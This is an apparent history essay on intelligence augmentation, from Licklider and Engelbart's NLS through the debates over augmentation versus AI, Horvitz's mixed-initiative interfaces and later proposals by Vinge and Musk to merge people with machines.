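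Licklider and Taylor had attended such a meeting, run by Engelbart. The participants sat around a square of tables with six television monitors in the middle, and anyone could move a pointer on the screens with a mouse. Speakers showed outlines of their talks and opened the underlying files when somebody wanted details. Licklider and Taylor wrote that the group did in two days what might normally have taken a week. Their estimate is weak evidence of augmentation because they were enthusiastic participants and had no comparison group.

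Licklider and Taylor also described how to connect distant groups. About half a dozen communities, some of which together served around a thousand people, already shared interactive computers, and the Pentagon's agency was planning a network to join 14 different machines. That network became the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. A small "message processor" at each site would pass messages along and correct errors, so that people could use programs written for computers unlike their own. They put the cost at about $16 an hour per person, the same as their estimate for a day trip from Boston to Washington, and expected it to fall. They predicted communities based on "common interest" instead of location.

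Each user would also have an OLIVER, a set of programs named after the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge. It would record what its owner read and bought, learn whom they respected, and handle minor matters for them. This gave the computer more discretion than Licklider had planned in 1960, because an OLIVER would have to decide which matters were minor.

Licklider and Taylor expected people to be happier when they could choose their companions by shared interests. They thought the effect on society would depend on whether being online was "a privilege or a right". If only a favoured group had access to "intelligence amplification", the network could widen the gap in intellectual opportunity.

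## Engelbart's augmentation of human intellect, 1962 to 1968

Engelbart, who ran the meeting that impressed Licklider and Taylor, had been committed to the idea of such tools since early 1951, according to his 1980s retrospective *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*. He set out his plan in the 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, written at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California for the US Air Force. He knew Licklider's 1960 paper and thought it made the clearest general case for using modern computers in this way. Licklider had mainly asked what computers still lacked, while Engelbart also asked how people would have to change the way they worked.

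### The system to be improved

Engelbart defined augmentation by its results. An augmented person would understand a complex situation faster or better, or get a useful grasp of one that had been too complex before, and would find solutions faster or find better ones. He had in mind the work of diplomats, executives, scientists, lawyers and designers on problems lasting from 20 minutes to 20 years. He excluded "isolated clever tricks that help in particular situations". By his definition, a program that only flags fake hotel reviews would be at most a small part of augmentation.

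He named four means by which people already extend their natural abilities:

- Artifacts are physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as pencils, typewriters and computers.
- Language covers the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols that stand for them. Arabic numerals, for example, usually suit numerical work better than Roman ones.
- Methodology is the set of procedures and strategies with which a person organises work towards a goal.
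- Training gives the person enough skill with the other three to use them in practice.

Engelbart used the term H-LAM/T system for a human using the language, artifacts and methodology in which he or she is trained. He studied this system as a whole because its parts depend on each other. For example, a computer that can rearrange an argument is of little use to someone who has no method for setting one out.

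In Engelbart's view, everyone who functions in a modern society already relies on aids. A doctor with a notebook, a medical vocabulary and years of training is already an H-LAM/T system. The "person alone" in a modern experiment is therefore someone using older aids, and any measured gain is the difference between two augmented systems.

Engelbart also thought it unlikely that people's effectiveness was limited by their intelligence. He gave no measurements to support this, but much of his programme depends on it. If the limit lies in tools and methods, redesigning them could bring large gains without making anyone cleverer. He saw no reason why these gains should not be comparable to the improvement in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats.

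### How a small change spreads

In Engelbart's analysis, every intellectual task consists of smaller processes, which consist of still smaller ones. To write a memo, someone plans it, develops the content, composes the text, produces a copy and distributes it. Producing the copy involves typing words, and typing a word involves moving fingers. Each person has a repertoire of such capabilities and uses many of them in more than one task.

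Some of these processes happen entirely within the person, such as thinking of an argument, and others entirely within an artifact, such as the movement of a typewriter's linkages after someone presses a key. Most of a professional's daily tasks are composite, meaning they combine both kinds. A person might plan a short memo in their head before typing it, but a long one needs pencil and paper from the planning stage.

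Somebody also has to decide which process comes next. Engelbart compared this supervision to a chain of contractors, each of whom plans a job, hands out parts of it and checks the results. In intellectual work, one person fills all these roles, usually without training for most of them. Supervision takes time away from the problem itself, so a computer that only helped with plans and records could still be valuable. It would help most when people wanted to change a plan, because revising it on paper took so much effort that they often kept the old one.

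Engelbart used an imaginary writing machine to show how one improvement could affect the rest. It was a fast electric typewriter that printed each letter with a hidden code in the ink. The writer could run a pen-shaped reader along a printed line, and the machine would type the same words again. It would store what it had read, so the writer could scan faster than it typed. The writer could then assemble a new draft from passages of old ones, typing only the new words by hand.

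If someone spends ten hours on a paper and two of them on retyping, a machine that removed all the retyping would save 20% of the time. Engelbart expected more benefit from how the writer would then change their way of working. Because text would be easy to reorder, the writer could draft freely, putting down thoughts in any order. The writer could also pursue more complicated lines of thought, and keep special files to use in current work and expand with material from it. Those files would make more elaborate procedures practical.

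Changes could also spread downwards. A new procedure might make a simple ability useful for the first time. For example, a writer who had never labelled paragraphs by topic might start doing so once the machine could copy them into new drafts.

Engelbart expected computers to improve intellectual work in a cycle. Better ways of arranging symbols would help people form better concepts, which would improve their understanding, and they could then devise still better ways of arranging symbols. He thought that most people who imagined computers helping with intellectual work saw only a "one-pass improvement", in which the computer speeds up what people already do.

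Some of this came from Engelbart's own experience of keeping notes, for eight years, on cards with notched edges, which let him pick out every card on a topic with a needle. He once tried to write a project memo by putting each thought on its own card. He soon sorted the cards into groups for the memo's purpose, organisation and content, and each group divided again. But copying phrases between cards was tedious, and he couldn't link a statement to the others that had led to it. Keeping track of the cards left him too little attention for the memo. Like Licklider's record of his working hours, this is one person's evidence of where the difficulty lay, and it cannot show how much a better tool would help.

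The theory is also hard to test. It plausibly predicts that a new tool may do little until people reorganise their work around it, so a disappointing trial can always be blamed on poor methods or too little training. A fair test would have to specify in advance how long people should practise and what methods they should use.

### The pencil and the brick

Engelbart went further and suggested that the means of handling symbols affect how people think. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that a culture's language limits its view of the world. Engelbart proposed a "Neo-Whorfian hypothesis" that both a culture's language and its capacity for intellectual work depend on how individuals can manipulate symbols outside their heads. For example, a shepherd with 27 sheep can remember the number, but without numbers would have to remember what each sheep looked like. Writing lets people put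 symbols on paper, and Engelbart saw the computer as the next stage, in which a machine would rearrange the symbols almost instantly.

It was easier to test the idea in reverse, by making writing harder. Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and compared it with other ways of writing the sentence "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization."

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 seconds |
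| Ordinary pencil | 20 seconds |
| Pencil tied to a brick | 65 seconds |
| Pencil tied to a brick, in large letters | 42 seconds |

The brick made handwriting take more than three times as long, or about twice as long when the letters were large. It also made the writing less precise and tired the hand and arm. Engelbart asked what civilisation would be like if people had never had a better tool. He thought governments and merchants would have kept different records, and the effort of writing out long arguments or calculations would have discouraged many people from developing new ideas.

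The timings are for one short sentence written by an unpractised hand, so they are weak evidence of what a culture used to brick-sized pencils would achieve. Engelbart claimed only that the exercise gave his hypothesis a little intuitive support. Speed also seems to be only part of the matter. Typing was almost three times as fast as ordinary handwriting in his test, but it is doubtful that typists thought very differently from people who wrote by hand. A typewriter produces words faster but does not make them easier to rearrange, and Engelbart considered rearrangement essential.

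*A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), a shorter version of the report, omits the brick from its discussion of the hypothesis but keeps another example, a cheap pocket device that could find any dictionary entry in under three seconds. Engelbart asked how such a device might change vocabulary, education and the running of organisations. Smartphones now make lookup that quick, but they have changed so many other things that its effect would be hard to isolate.

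Engelbart later returned to the brick test. In remarks reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Research Forms* (2024), he called it "only a matter of happenstance" that people's bodies and tools let them write as fast as they do. The accompanying commentary treats the brick as an exercise in questioning familiar designs, not as an argument that technology determines thought. That reading is weaker than the 1962 hypothesis, but the test supports it better.

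### Where the amplified intelligence is

During the study, people joked that Engelbart's group was looking for an "intelligence amplifier", a term of Ashby's. Engelbart at first rejected the term because it seemed to mean making people more intelligent, and he wanted a better match between the intelligence they already had and the problems they faced.

Engelbart changed his mind after considering where a computer's apparent intelligence comes from. A program is made of statements. Each statement stands for simpler operations, which the computer carries out with circuits made of transistors and resistors. No part at any level is intelligent by itself. He concluded that intelligence depends on how the parts are organised, and he thought the same was true of nerve cells in the brain. He called this "synergism", which his dictionary defined as cooperation whose total effect exceeds the sum of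 the separate effects.

Engelbart could now accept the term "intelligence amplification" without implying any increase in native intelligence. The amplified intelligence belongs to the whole H-LAM/T system, and language, artifacts, methodology and training are the amplifier. He wrote that, in this sense, people had been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries.

Engelbart's synergism differs from synergy as researchers now measure it. He said that the system would show more intelligence than an unaided human could, which is augmentation, but he did not compare the system with the computer alone. He also did not say how to add up the separate effects of a person, a notation and a display, so his definition gives no number that an experiment could check.

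Although Engelbart attributed intelligence to the whole system, he gave the person a special place in it. He assumed that the decisive step in solving a complex problem would come from the user's own understanding, and that the basic purpose of the earlier steps was to build that understanding. A machine that gave a correct answer its user could not follow would have failed to provide much of what he wanted, even if the person and machine performed well together.

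### A clerk for a trained user

Engelbart called the computer a "clerk". In his opening example, an architect designs a building on a screen about three feet across. The architect enters the walls and floors, and the computer shows them in place on the hillside from any angle. When the architect checks for glare, the computer calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

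A longer example, also fictional, is a demonstration by an experienced user named Joe. He enters text at up to about 180 words a minute using two sets of keys, one for each hand, and presses several keys at once to produce whole words or common endings. More important, he can record how his ideas depend on each other. If a proposal to move an office rested on claims about rent and travel times, Joe would link the proposal to those claims and each claim to its evidence. He could then follow the links to find which conclusions to recheck if the rent estimate changed. The screen could also show the whole argument as a network, which is hard to draw on paper and even harder to revise.

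Joe has to learn a good deal to use the system. Engelbart thought users should be able to write programs for themselves, just as someone with a home workshop should know how to change a drill bit. Licklider had wanted to put more of the burden on the machine by having it recognise ordinary speech. Engelbart expected speech recognition to improve but thought a very powerful system could do without it. His approach could begin sooner because it did not depend on solving that problem, but only people willing to train could use it.

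The "clerk" is closer to the partner in Licklider's symbiosis than the word suggests. Joe rates his clerk well below any human assistant he would hire, but Licklider did not expect the partners to be equals either. Joe's computer can point out inconsistencies and weak statements in an argument, and when he wants to name and define a new concept, it directs the process by asking him a series of questions. Engelbart was less interested in how closely person and computer were coupled than in whether the person had learned methods that made the coupling useful.

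Licklider and Engelbart disagreed most clearly about the future. Licklider proposed symbiosis for the years before machines surpassed people. Engelbart set no such limit and expected improvements to continue until every discipline that could contribute had come to a standstill. He had good reasons to expect the whole system to keep getting better, but his theory doesn't guarantee that the person will keep an important share of the work, because improved artifacts can take over one composite process after another.

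### Using each gain to make the next

Engelbart recommended that researchers start by augmenting themselves. Building tools for complex intellectual work is itself such work, so the researchers' first results should help them produce the next ones. He described the researchers as lifting themselves "by the bootstraps", and this strategy became known as bootstrapping.

Engelbart chose computer programming as the first task to augment. Programmers often work alone, already use computers and write in languages with an exact grammar, which makes it easier for a machine to help them. Their results are fairly easy to check, since a program either works or doesn't. Above all, the research would require a lot of programming, so any improvement in programming would speed up the research.

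Under the plan, a group of four to six people would first build simple tools for writing and rearranging text on a screen, then use these to build more advanced ones. Once they had shown that the idea worked, one group would continue to improve the researchers' tools and another would turn the results into systems for outsiders. Each outside user would get basic tools and the means to extend them. Engelbart recognised that persuading people to adopt the new techniques might eventually become the hardest part.

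Whether bootstrapping produces lasting growth depends on how quickly the returns diminish. If each round of tool-building makes a group 10% more productive, the group will be about 2.6 times as productive after ten rounds. But if the first round brings a 10% gain and each later round brings half the percentage gain of the one before, the total improvement will never exceed about 21%. Engelbart expected one improvement to set off others, but had no data on how large the later ones would be.

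Engelbart also decided not to measure results carefully at first. His earlier plan had included controlled experiments with specially trained subjects. By 1962 he preferred to let the group work freely, with only enough formal method to tell whether an innovation helped and which of two worked better. He expected real progress to be obvious, because programmers would finish working programs sooner or find faults faster. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, he thought the group should become more scientific.

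This was a reasonable way to explore an unfamiliar field quickly, but a poor test of whether augmentation worked. The people who built the tools would also judge them, and would have had far more practice with them than anyone else. They might also become more productive just by gaining experience as programmers. A comparison group using ordinary tools would have helped to separate these effects.

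The 1962 report therefore contains no measured gain from augmentation. Its only timings from an actual trial are for the brick, which slowed the writer down. In the fictional part of the report, Joe says that three people using the system together are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without it, and that newcomers gained valuable skills from just 15 hours of training. Engelbart presented the whole framework as a hypothesis to test, and in 1963 he warned readers not to treat it as "a detailed prediction or a collection of factual statements".

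### The oN-Line System and the 1968 demonstration

Engelbart's group at SRI put the plan into practice by building the oN-Line System (NLS). According to the Computer History Museum, NLS was in a sense the only big thing he and his teams ever built. Users wrote text as an outline of numbered statements. They could hide the details to see only the main headings, move a whole branch with one command, or link a statement to another file. They could now do on screen much of what Engelbart had been unable to do with his cards.

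In an interview for *The Mouse and the Desktop*, Engelbart recalled that people who worked closely with a screen needed some way to select the objects on it. His solution was the mouse, which the engineer Bill English developed and which became the group's best-known artifact.

Users held the mouse in one hand and could type with the other on a keyset, a small device with five keys like those of a piano. They pressed the keys in combinations called chords, of which there were 31 (2⁵ − 1). According to *Design Considerations*, a 1973 paper on the group's equipment, 26 of the chords stood for the letters of the alphabet. The three buttons on the mouse extended the range. A skilled user could enter a short command with one hand while pointing at its target with the other, without reaching for the main keyboard. The keyset is a good example of Engelbart's approach because it was of little use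 until the user had learned the chords.

On 9 December 1968, Engelbart demonstrated NLS for about 90 minutes to roughly a thousand people at a computer conference in San Francisco. The computer was about 30 miles away at SRI. He edited text on a large projected screen, sorted a shopping list into categories and jumped between linked documents. Colleagues joined him by video from the laboratory, and one of them worked with him on a shared display. The group also showed that it kept its own program code in NLS and was using the system to develop the system, as the bootstrapping plan required.

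The demonstration showed that one interactive system could combine all these functions, at a time when most programmers still submitted their work on punched cards and waited for the results. It did not measure augmentation, since nobody performed the same task with and without NLS, and the people at the controls were experts who had built it. The group did run timed tests of selection devices in the 1960s, including the mouse, a light pen and a joystick. Those tests helped the group choose a device but could not show whether people solved problems better with the whole system.

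Computer companies later adopted much of what the audience saw. *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing* describes an industry that spent some 20 years implementing his ideas without realising it and mostly ignored his larger vision. The designer Bret Victor, quoted in List Apart's *Douglas Engelbart and the Means to an End*, similarly complained that remembering Engelbart for his inventions is like crediting the inventor of writing with "inventing the pencil".

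The fate of the two hand-held devices supports the complaint. The mouse, which a beginner can use within minutes, became standard, and the keyset almost disappeared. By the time personal computers were common, Engelbart's laboratory had declined, and buyers received many of his artifacts with little of the methodology and training he considered equally important. The spread of personal computers therefore did not test his main hypothesis, that people would gain most by redesigning their tools and working methods together.

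## Augmentation and artificial intelligence as rival research programmes, 1962 to 1999

Engelbart's laboratory shared its main sponsor with the leading American artificial intelligence laboratories. In 1962 Licklider became the first head of the Information Processing Techniques Office at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funded research for the US Defense Department. The office paid for time-sharing, AI and Engelbart's work on augmentation. Barnes (1997), in *Douglas Carl Engelbart*, dates the approval of Engelbart's first ARPA grant to early 1963. At Licklider's request, Engelbart's group linked its laboratory to a time-sharing computer several hundred miles away in Santa Monica. The group could not afford to build an interactive system until Robert Taylor, then at NASA, read Engelbart's 1962 report and found him more money.

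Until 1969, the people who ran the ARPA office were best known for their interest in interactive computing. Licklider wanted symbiosis first. His successor, Ivan Sutherland, had written Sketchpad, an early program for drawing on a screen, and Taylor followed Sutherland. They decided how much money the AI laboratories received, and they were generous even though they were hardly partisans of AI.

It is hard to say exactly how generous the support for AI was, because the budgets overlapped. In the history *AI and HCI*, Grudin (2009), who had worked in both fields, gives Project MAC at MIT as an example of this support. The project's funding began at $14 million for 1963 and rose to over $20 million a year in the late 1960s, in 2009 dollars. But much of its work was on time-sharing, and its name stood for both "machine-aided cognition" and "multiple-access computer".

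The two programmes also used the same machines. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was an early advocate of time-sharing. Engelbart's group got its own time-sharing computer in 1968, a model developed from an ARPA project at Berkeley. In 1970 the group rewrote its software for the PDP-10, which many AI laboratories also used.

### Two laboratories near Stanford

Markoff (2024), in *Two computer scientists, two visions*, describes McCarthy and Engelbart, who both had Pentagon funding, as working on either side of Stanford University with "diametrically opposed" aims.

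| | Engelbart's laboratory at SRI | McCarthy's Stanford AI Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Help people handle complex problems | Build a machine with all of a person's mental and physical abilities, within about a decade |
| Sponsors | The Air Force and SRI at first, then ARPA and NASA | Mainly ARPA |
| Work | NLS, the mouse, shared screens, an online journal | Robot arms, a camera-guided cart, speech recognition, programming languages |
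| Later history | SRI sold the rights to NLS in 1978 | Became part of the university's computer science department around 1980 |

The two programmes differed more clearly in their aims than in their work. McCarthy's researchers also built interactive tools for themselves, and the composer John Chowning used their computer to develop a method of synthesising sound that Yamaha later used in its keyboards. At Engelbart's own institute, SRI, another group was building Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its own movements. Barnes writes that people in AI were not interested when Engelbart looked for an established discipline on which to base his framework, which suggests indifference more than rivalry.

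Markoff adds that augmentation and replacement can have similar effects on employment. If a tool lets each person do more, an employer may need fewer people.

ARPA continued to fund Engelbart's laboratory after the 1968 demonstration. In 1969 the laboratory became the second site on the ARPANET, and it volunteered to run the network's information centre. The laboratory's online journal kept a permanent record of its notes and discussions. Within five years the journal had assigned some 30,000 catalogue numbers, about two-thirds of them to items written in the system and the rest to paper documents. The laboratory's staff grew to about 35.

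But the staff found bootstrapping exhausting. According to Barnes, the system changed every six to eight months, and its builders were also the experiment's subjects, who repeatedly had to learn new roles and methods. Engelbart brought in psychologists, who observed that people who resisted learning a system were just as unwilling to give it up later. Using his own team as test subjects did, however, give him quick feedback on each innovation, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*.

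Several members, including Bill English, who had built the first mouse, left for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a few miles away. Taylor had already gone there. PARC's researchers put many of Engelbart's ideas into small computers for individual users, whereas NLS served a whole group from one large machine.

ARPA eventually ended its support. Barnes gives no reason, but Congress had been pressing the Pentagon since about 1970 to pay only for research with a direct military use. ARPA was also cutting AI, and closed its large speech-understanding programme in 1975, so competition from AI is not a convincing explanation. The staff who went to PARC joined a richer laboratory that also worked on interactive computing, rather than moving into AI.

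The staff shrank to about a dozen, and finally only Engelbart was left with the software. Tymshare bought the commercial rights in 1978 and sold the system as Augment to customers including the US Air Force. Augment still needed a large computer, and sales declined as personal computers spread in the 1980s.

### Whether one field rose as the other fell

Grudin argues that AI competed for money and talent with human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. In his account, HCI languished when AI was in favour and thrived during "AI winters", when funding for AI fell. By HCI he mainly means the researchers around SIGCHI, a professional group formed in 1982.

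Three episodes support him. Around 1960, after early AI programs had disappointed, managers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory looked for new uses for their large computers and let Sutherland use one for Sketchpad. In the mid-1970s, British and American funding for AI shrank, and influential HCI groups formed at PARC, IBM and Bell Labs. Around 1990, the defence agency cut its AI funding again. Attendance at the main American AI conference, which had peaked at 4,000 to 5,000 in 1986–88, fell below 2,000 in 1991, while many computer science departments hired their first HCI staff.

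Other facts in Grudin's history fit the claim badly:

- Engelbart's best years, from 1963 to the early 1970s, were also good years for AI, and the same office paid for both.
- SIGCHI held its first conference in 1983, the year in which US government funding for AI began to climb steeply.
- The Macintosh made graphical interfaces a commercial success in the mid-1980s and drew computer scientists into HCI, also during an AI boom.
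- During the AI winter of the 1990s, the US National Science Foundation moved much of its budget for human interaction to AI topics.

The last of these is good evidence that the fields competed, but the AI winter cost HCI money then. Grudin also gives no HCI budgets over time to compare with the AI figures. The price of computers may explain more. HCI researchers mostly studied products that many people could afford, so their field grew as hardware became cheaper, whereas AI needed expensive machines and long-term government funding. One field could therefore grow while the other shrank, without either causing the other's change.

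The way projects were labelled makes the test harder still. The US defence agency's Strategic Computing Initiative, whose annual budget reached $400 million in 1988 (in 2009 dollars), promised a self-driving vehicle, a "pilot's associate" and a battle-management system, but delivered none of them. Grudin counts all three as AI, although the last two would have helped people make decisions, much as Licklider had wanted to help his imaginary commander.

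### Craft skill and human-centred systems

In Europe the argument was more about work than research budgets. Mike Cooley, an Irish-born engineer and trade unionist, took part in workplace activism at the British company Lucas Aerospace in the 1970s. He received the Right Livelihood Award in 1981 for promoting "human-centred, socially useful production" (Lowry, 2020).

Cooley (1987), in *Human Centred Systems*, objected to one common idea of symbiosis, in which the computer does the routine parts of design and the person the creative parts. He compared it to Frederick Taylor's scientific management, which moved planning from workers to managers and left the workers to follow minute instructions. Cooley argued that designers cannot split their work this way because they keep moving between calculation and judgement, and nobody can specify beforehand when they have calculated enough to start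 judging.

One of his examples was HARNESS, a program for designing buildings. It stored ready-made architectural elements, and the architect could only choose how to arrange them along a route through the building. Local-authority architects reported that colleagues who had used such systems for two or three years struggled to find ordinary design work, because employers thought they had lost their skills.

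The objection applies well to a designer who allocates functions from a list. It is less fair to Licklider, who expected the contributions of person and computer to blend. Some of Cooley's evidence is also doubtful. He cited experiments in which an engineer's efficiency at a screen fell by 30–40% in the first hour and 70–80% in the second. That is hard to reconcile with the millions of people who now work at screens all day.

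Cooley illustrated his alternative with the lathe. To automate one, a programmer normally described the path of the cutting tool in symbols for points, lines and surfaces. Under "part programming by doing", a skilled turner would instead move a crank or joystick while watching a simulated tool cut a simulated workpiece, and the machine would use those movements as its program. Both methods automate the cutting, but the second relies on what the turner knows.

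The British control engineer Howard Rosenbrock took a similar approach to intellectual work. His software drew displays from which a designer could judge whether a control system was stable, how fast it responded and how sensitive it was to disturbances. If the design was unsatisfactory, the displays suggested how to improve it. Rosenbrock contrasted this with breaking design into a series of simple choices that somebody with less training could make. He called that alternative "a loss of nerve, a loss of belief in human abilities".

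A test of augmentation might favour the path he rejected. A program that offers good ready-made options may improve a novice's results enormously, while better displays may improve an expert's only a little. Cooley and Rosenbrock would still have preferred the displays, because they cared about whether people kept and developed their skill as well as about the quality of the product.

Cooley thought large companies ignored the lathe method for political reasons, not technical ones. Employers also had a financial motive, since jobs that need less skill usually pay less. Cooley placed more hope in a project under ESPRIT, a European research programme, in which nine partners from three countries set out to design a complete human-centred manufacturing system. His employer, the Greater London Enterprise Board, coordinated the project.

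*Human Machine Symbiosis* (Gill, 1996) presented human-centred design as a symbiosis of human capability and machine capacity. Its proponents valued tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words, and wanted workers to help design the systems they would use. Licklider had required neither, and he said little about who would own the computer or decide how the work changed.

### Brooks's case for the mind and the machine

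Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers, put the American case for augmentation most bluntly. In a 1994 lecture to a computer graphics conference, published as *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II* (Brooks, 1996), he reduced his thesis to "IA > AI", where IA stood for intelligence amplifying systems. He said that at any given level of technology, "a machine and a mind can beat a mind-imitating machine working by itself".

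Brooks thought AI had taken too much public money and, worse, too many of the best computer scientists of a generation. His example of a disappointing result was the expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists. He said that beyond about 2,500 to 3,000 rules, it became extremely hard to check whether a changed rule was consistent with the others. This may be because any two rules might conflict, so 300 rules make about 45,000 pairs to check, and 3,000 make about 4.5 million.

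His main claim amounts to a prediction that the pair will outscore the AI. An ideal pair would do at least as well as the AI, because the person can use the AI system as a tool, which gives the pair everything the AI has plus a human mind. But a real person may overrule good advice, as the people judging hotel reviews did in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, and to win, the person must also contribute something the machine lacks. Brooks was willing to test his claim with chess. Once a computer could beat the world champion, he wanted to see the champion play it again with a good chess tool, and he would bet on the champion.

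Brooks's own laboratory at Chapel Hill built displays that let chemists feel simulated forces as they fitted one molecule into another, which made the task up to twice as fast. In the lecture he gave no score for a computer doing the fitting alone, so this is evidence of augmentation but not of synergy. Brooks judged such tools by whether they were easy enough for full professors to use and productive enough that they would choose to, since doctoral students will put up with anything that moves their theses along.

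### Direct manipulation or software agents

By 1997 much of the argument had moved to the design of ordinary software. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of MIT debated the issue at two conferences that year, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from their debates.

Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the result within about a tenth of a second and can reverse what they did. He wanted users to feel in control so that they would take responsibility for their decisions. One of his displays plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and the number of days they had waited for a decision on their treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, and many had waited far longer. The display also showed some odd lines, which his group first took for a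 bug but later found represented young people from one county, all brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to look for every pattern of that kind.

Maes argued that people would have to delegate to software agents, because the web was too large, disorderly and changeable to display on a screen and most of its new users had no training. She used "agent" to mean software that learns one user's interests, takes the initiative and keeps running while the user does something else. Kasbah, one of her group's agents, would sell a second-hand CD by asking $12 at first and going no lower than $9 over two months. Maes also argued that there are some jobs people do not want to do themselves. She said she would leave engine repairs to someone else even if her car had a perfect interface for doing them, and she accepted that she would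 therefore never learn about cars.

Maes had cited autofocus cameras as a kind of agent. Shneiderman replied with a story about his own autofocus camera, which a colleague had used to photograph the debate. The colleague did not know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, and almost all the pictures showed a sharp poster behind blurred speakers. Shneiderman argued that people need some understanding of an agent to use it well.

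Shneiderman and Maes ended closer together than the title suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must be able to understand and bypass the agents. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" to adaptive software, as long as it worked out of sight and the interface stayed predictable. Maes thought they disagreed largely because he studied professionals working with well-organised data, while she studied untrained people on the web. She also limited her claims to tasks in which a mistake does little harm.

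Neither Shneiderman nor Maes presented a trial comparing the two approaches on the same task, although Shneiderman ended with a plea for studies of real users. Lieberman (2009), whose program Letizia had been one of Maes's examples, called the wider quarrel between HCI and AI counterproductive. He thought HCI researchers were wrong to dismiss AI as unreliable, and AI researchers were wrong to regard interfaces as cosmetic.

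### Deciding when the machine should act

In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a way to combine the approaches. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* listed twelve principles for software in which either the person or the program may take the next step. They include considering the user's attention, asking when in doubt, and doing less but doing it correctly. He illustrated them with LookOut, a program that read the email a user had opened and offered to add any meeting mentioned there to the calendar.

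LookOut first estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. Its developers had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. It then compared the expected utility of its options, meaning the average value to the user once each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. If *p* is the probability that the user wants help, then

expected utility of acting = *p* × (value of acting if wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting if unwanted)

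The same formula applies to waiting and to asking the user first. Suppose the values, on a scale from 0 to 1, are these:

| Option | Help wanted | Help not wanted | Expected utility at *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.52 |

The program should ask at 60%. At 90%, it should open the calendar and fill in the appointment, because acting scores 0.92 and asking still scores 0.80.

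If the program could not ask, it would need only one threshold. Acting and waiting are equally good when 0.2 + 0.8*p* = 1 − 0.8*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5. With the option of asking, the program waits below 25%, asks between 25% and 75%, and acts above 75%. These thresholds change with the situation. If the user is absorbed in other work, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying, and its value might fall from 0.2 to 0. The program should then be at least 80% sure before acting, assuming that the value of asking has not changed.

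Horvitz found that people wanted more time to read long messages before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer to offer it on those messages. When LookOut could not identify a day and time, it showed the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

Unlike a Fitts list, Horvitz's rule assigns one action at a time, so the same task may go to the program in one message and to the person in the next. This flexibility makes the program harder to predict, which was Shneiderman's worry. LookOut partly addressed this by letting users set the thresholds, call up the service with a click or turn off its automatic behaviour.

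The calculation depends on accurate estimates of what people want and of how much interruptions annoy them, and someone has to assign the annoyance a numerical value. A program that is overconfident about what people want will interrupt them too often. Horvitz reported studies of timing, but no comparison of how well people managed their calendars with and without LookOut.

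## Proposals to raise human intelligence itself, 1993 to 2026

In the 1990s, writers on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) began to use "intelligence amplification" to also mean changing people's own abilities, or joining brain and computer, so that people could keep pace with machines. Engelbart had denied that augmentation meant raising native intelligence, but that was the goal for some of these writers.

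The newer proposals aim to narrow the difference between people and machines, whereas complementarity relies on that difference. Suppose a person and a program each answer 80% of a set of questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right on 96% of the questions, so a good way of choosing between their answers could do better than either. If they fail on the same questions, choosing between them cannot give more than 80%. A person who became more capable but still made human mistakes might remain a useful partner, but the proposals do not depend on that.

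### Vinge's other route to superhuman intelligence

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, the American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The new intelligence could then create still greater intelligence, faster and faster, until nobody could predict what came next.

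Most people who imagined creating superhuman intelligence had an AI project in mind. Vinge thought that large computer networks and their users might together become superhumanly intelligent, or that a person might be so closely connected to a computer as to count as superhumanly intelligent. He called this approach Intelligence Amplification, or IA. He also mentioned that biologists might improve the brain directly.

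Vinge thought IA was very likely a much easier route than AI alone. He reasoned that the hardest problems of building an intelligent being were already solved in humans, so adding to a working mind ought to be easier than working out what a mind is and then building a machine that does everything it does.

That argument looks weaker now. A working brain isn't necessarily easy to improve, since nobody fully understands its design and surgeons cannot freely experiment on it. But AI developers did not have to understand the mind first, because they could train networks on data.

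Many of Vinge's suggested projects fit the approach of Licklider and Engelbart. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and decision-support programs to take guidance from the user as well as give advice. Other projects would connect computers directly to the nervous system. He thought a brain link carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would have to place a huge web of electrodes with great precision. Adding a channel alongside the brain's existing ones would be harder still, so he proposed trying it in animal embryos, while the brain was forming.

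Vinge had hoped to find that IA was clearly safer than AI, but he admitted that he had not. One reviewer pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people carry instincts from an evolutionary past in which competition was deadly, so a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human.

### Musk's case for a faster connection

Elon Musk made the brain-computer route famous through Neuralink, the implant company he co-founded in 2016. In a 2018 interview, summarised in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that people must merge with machines to overcome the threat from AI, and that Neuralink's long-term aspiration was "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence". Otherwise, he warned, people might end up like gorillas and chimpanzees, living in small corners of a world run by a cleverer species. He thought the technology was about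 a decade away.

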